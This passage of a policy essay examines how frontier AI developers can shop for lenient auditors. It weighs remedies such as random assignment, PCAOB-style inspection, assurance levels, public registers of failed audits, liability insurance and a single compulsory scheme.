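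The new system was also expensive. The fee nearly doubled, the back-checks cost extra, and the researchers covered this with money they had raised for the study. A permanent version would need a levy on the plants or a public budget.

### Could a lottery work with so few AI assessors?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. But the main benefit of random assignment depends little on the number of assessors. If a public body drew lots between just two assessors and paid them both, neither would get more work by being lenient.

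Rules against conflicts of interest can shrink an already small pool of auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would have to assess. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company under audit and require a waiting period before auditors move to or from a developer. Suppose four teams can assess safeguards against biological weapons, but one has recently advised the developer and the leader of another owns shares in the developer. A lottery to assign the auditor would then include only two teams, and the developer could prepare for both.

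It would also be hard to punish a bad assessor. Gujarat's board could strike off one firm and still have dozens left, but a government with only two assessors might keep a poor one because the other couldn't do all the work.

Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client would also be difficult to apply to AI. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord would get about 17% of its fees from each, if they all paid the same. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also work for smaller companies.

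The back-checks would be harder to copy than the lottery. The concentration of dust in a chimney has a true value that a second team can measure with the same equipment. There is no such value for whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate", so it is unclear which assessor deserves the bonus for accuracy. The Gujarat design would suit hiring software better, because many firms could audit it and a second team could recalculate shortlisting rates from the same applications.

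A central body can pay assessors without choosing them by lottery. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by a non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. The non-profit's staff could match specialists to models, which a lottery can't do. But if developers paid into the fund voluntarily, they could stop paying after a harsh report, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

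Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026, before the market grew much larger, on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Under the White House accord, however, companies hire their own auditors.

Standardising assessment contracts would cost less. Developers now negotiate each assessment privately and can influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor may publish. Some don't reveal who the assessor was. Standard terms on access, independence and reporting would stop developers from choosing the assessor that asks to see the least, though they could still choose the one that judges most leniently.

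### Inspecting the auditors

American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress kept that arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to watch the auditors. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

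Some foreign governments stopped the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the board could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, so the inspections probably caused much of the difference.

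Inspectors can also direct auditors' attention to a particular problem. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, describe a period when auditors were issuing fewer and fewer adverse opinions on clients' internal controls. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems, and the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on internal control audits. DeFond and Lennox found that when inspectors reported more failings, auditors later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounting errors warranted them, and audit fees rose.

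These results matter for AI because clients still chose and paid their auditors. Oversight apparently made auditors more willing to give bad news to the clients who paid them. Investors noticed too. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings reports once public oversight began.

The inspection reports are less useful for choosing a good auditor. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that seriously critical reports were associated with worse audits among smaller firms. Among the large firms that the board inspects every year, the results conflicted, and the reports didn't seem to distinguish good audits from bad.

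An overseer can also become too lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the PCAOB, which has a new board and fewer resources, may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. It quotes a law firm's view that there has "never been a better time" to challenge the board's findings. This is only a suspicion so far, but it points to a weakness in relying on one overseer. If that overseer becomes lenient, every auditor can too, and clients no longer need to shop for a lenient one.

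Accreditation bodies oversee the ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers they accredit, but a certifier knows when an assessor is watching it work. PCAOB inspectors choose from audits that a firm has already finished, so the firm can't reserve its best work for the audits they inspect.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could pay more than the civil service. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, issue fines, and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They also want to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would show how much a developer could gain by shopping, which nobody knows for AI today.

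The proposal includes an accreditation programme with several tiers below this body. The lowest tier would test knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Extra training could bring in university researchers, who have many of the skills and often have no stake in a developer.

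They also describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Main evidence | What an auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited testing, and largely the company's own account | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit |
| AAL-2 | Mostly direct evidence gathered over months | Deliberate, long-running concealment | $1 million or more per audit |
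| AAL-3 | Access to everything the company does, with monitoring for years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Monitoring designed to catch a determined and well-funded cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 looks very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-3, the auditor's pay could no longer come from the audited company.

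The levels would make shopping between schemes harder, because a buyer could see that one developer's "independent audit" was an AAL-1 and another's an AAL-2. Governments could also refuse to buy AI for hospitals or defence without an audit at a given level. But the levels describe how much an auditor sees, and an auditor who sees a lot can still be lenient, so repeating some of the audits would matter more than labelling them.

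A fee of $1 million is trivial for a company that earns billions, but most small vendors could not afford even AAL-1. Strict accreditation also keeps out new assessors. RTAU warned in 2023 that a very high bar could exclude start-ups that might bring better methods. The result can be a shortage of assessors, as with Europe's notified bodies for medical devices. The proposal's many contributors, not all of whom endorse every part, include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which might well get work from it.

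### Putting the failures on record

A public register could list every application to an assessor, including refused and withdrawn ones, along with changes of assessor and the scope and limits of each assessment. The AI Act already requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals, and a public register would let buyers see them too.

Suppose, as in the example of the five honest assessors, that an assessor passes 84% of good systems and 16% of weak ones, and that half of all systems are good. If developers can try up to five times and hide their failures, 58% of weak systems get a certificate, and only 63% of certified systems are good. A register of failed attempts lets buyers take them into account.

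| Public record | Chance that the system is good |
|---|---|
| A pass at the first attempt | 84% |
| One failure, then a pass | 50% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 16% |

If a system fails once and then passes, the two results cancel out, and the buyer knows no more about its quality than before any assessment. Buyers could therefore require more passes than failures. A weak system would then have a 19% chance of meeting the requirement within five attempts, compared with 16% in one, so shopping would barely help it. A good system that fails once through bad luck could still recover, and 98% of good systems would meet the requirement within five attempts.

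The calculation assumes that the assessors' errors are independent and that the system stays the same. If the developer fixes a fault after failing, the old failure should count for less, so the register also has to record which version each assessor examined. A developer could abuse this by making a trivial change and calling the result a new product.

Private rehearsals are another loophole. A developer could pay three consultants for a "readiness review", find out which methods give its system the best results, and then make one formal application. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the questions, metrics and success criteria before an audit starts. This stops anyone from changing the test after seeing the results, but it doesn't reveal earlier rehearsals.

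They also propose a public tracker that would show each company's safety policies, its lead auditor and recent conclusions. Audit reports would state which risks the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused, and the auditor would confirm that the published summary was fair. These disclosures most directly address shopping for a narrow scope. If the tracker lists only completed audits, though, it will omit the failed attempts that matter most in the calculation above.

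A register costs little to run, and the main burden falls on the companies that have to use it. Farhi and colleagues' model suggests that some developers would avoid strict certifiers if rejections were public. A published failure could also help somebody sue, which seems to be why some New York employers hid their bias audits. A voluntary register would attract mainly companies with nothing to hide, so a law or a group of large buyers would have to require it.

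### Insurers with money at stake

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, whereas a certifier that makes the same mistake keeps its fee. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of insured harm. An insurer that judges this correctly must charge at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses. A rival that puts the chance at 1% might win the client by charging $6 million, but it would then lose an average of $4 million a year.

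The law professor Gabriel Weil builds on this in the essay that LawAI republished. He proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, and check that insurers can pay. The insurers would employ the specialists or hire an outside evaluator, and could refuse to continue cover until a developer fixed a problem. Weil doubts that licensing verifiers can work, because a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would hardly need them.

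Supporters of licensed verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, a respected American product tester that manufacturers pay. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned down and so needed honest tests of electrical equipment. He prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate the safety of cars. Another post from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) adds that insurers can have better incentives than their clients. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, whereas a company that insures most of the street saves money on every house it covers.

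Many insurers want to insure less AI business. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single settlement.

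Insurers have reason to be cautious because they often can't see which models a client uses or whether its safety controls exist, and they have little history of losses to calculate from. A fault in one popular model could also bring claims from thousands of its users in the same week, whereas fires in Leeds and Bristol are unrelated.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss records, by charging more when they had little evidence. AI insurers could look at a model's training compute, test results and uses, and charge more if the developer hides them. The nuclear case is weaker support, though, because the 1957 law that created the American scheme also promised government money for losses beyond what private insurers would cover.

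A law that requires insurance nobody will sell is in effect a ban. Weil would accept this result for a developer whose practices are too dangerous to insure at a price it can afford. But an insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones may refuse to insure either.

For this reason, other writers want verification first. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks and that verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could provide one. CSIS also recommends licensed verifiers, and warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check clients' security. But if developers chose the verifiers, insurers would rely on the same assessments that shopping distorts. Weil's version avoids this because the insurer hires the evaluator.

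Very rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $5 billion of capital can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, half a percent of the total. Competition would push the premium towards $500,000.

Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes. He also thinks precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and monitoring, prevent many catastrophes too.

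AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money in advance, earn interest from the developer and lose the money if a defined disaster happened. The money would be available when needed, whereas an insurer could go bankrupt. But a bond covers only what investors have put in, and its contract needs a precise definition of the disaster.

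Insurance therefore looks promising for frequent, measurable harms, such as a support agent leaking customers' data, but it is a poor substitute for inspection when the harm could be catastrophic.

### One compulsory scheme

A government could stop developers from choosing between schemes by making one compulsory, as Congress did for organic food. Developers could still look for a lenient certifier within that scheme, and they could leave out their riskiest work unless the scheme specified what must be certified.

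A single scheme also gives lobbyists only one body to influence. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this danger by giving people from outside the AI and auditing industries a substantial share of the oversight body's board seats. Several governments would appoint and remove board members. This would make the body harder for one government or industry to capture, but probably slower to reach decisions.

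Standards already lag behind AI, since they usually take years to revise and AI can change within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals fixed and let the methods change. They would also tie each certificate to a particular model version and set of safeguards, so that it lapses or drops a level when something important changes.

A single compulsory scheme exposes every developer to the same mistake, but using several schemes can make it more likely that at least one flawed model passes. Suppose five developers' models have the same hidden flaw, and each scheme has a 20% chance of lacking the test that would reveal it. Under one compulsory scheme, there is a 20% chance that all five models pass. If each developer uses a different scheme and the gaps are independent, there is almost no chance that all five pass, but a 67% chance that at least one does.

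When a flaw in just one model could cause a catastrophe, five schemes working in isolation are therefore more dangerous than one. They become much safer if the first assessor to find the flaw warns the others. A government that permits several schemes should require assessors to share serious findings. If it imposes a single scheme, it should pay outsiders to look for flaws the scheme's assessors miss.

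### Britain's decision to start with people

The British government considered three ways to improve an assurance market of more than 500 firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put professionalisation first, which means certifying or registering individual assessors. It postponed certifying the processes that assessors use, such as bias audits, and accrediting assurance firms.

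Firms had told the department that they struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and auditing. Professional bodies such as BCS, the institute for IT professionals, already wanted a register, and the cyber security profession could serve as a model. But the department thought it was too early to create a regulated profession, because nobody had settled what an AI assessor needs to know.

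It raised more doubts about certifying processes. Many assessments are made to order, so there is no standard process to certify. A certificate could give the impression that experts agree on a method when they don't, and could discourage a firm from improving it. It also raised concerns about cost. In computer security, Common Criteria evaluations typically took six months to a year, and the price deterred many firms.

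Accreditation needs standards to accredit firms against, and the department found too few that fitted the range of services on sale.

This order makes sense if the main problem is a lack of skill. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) likewise found the field fragmented and largely ad hoc. But this order does much less to prevent shopping. Enron's auditors were qualified accountants, and a well-trained assessor can still lose a client by being strict. A professional register would help mainly if it removed people who approved bad systems, so that they couldn't move to another firm.

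According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS now leads the professionalisation work of a consortium that grew out of the roadmap. techUK, a trade association in the consortium, says that investors, insurers and buyers increasingly ask for evidence of assurance. If so, certificates may become more valuable before Britain has much control over who issues them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, is concerned with what assessors examine as well as who they are. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues similarly think that nearly everybody would be worse off if companies could earn legal protection through shallow audits.

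CDT considers New York City's law on hiring software too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Even if the city assigned bias auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund, repeated one audit in five and published every attempt, the audits would still not have to cover age.
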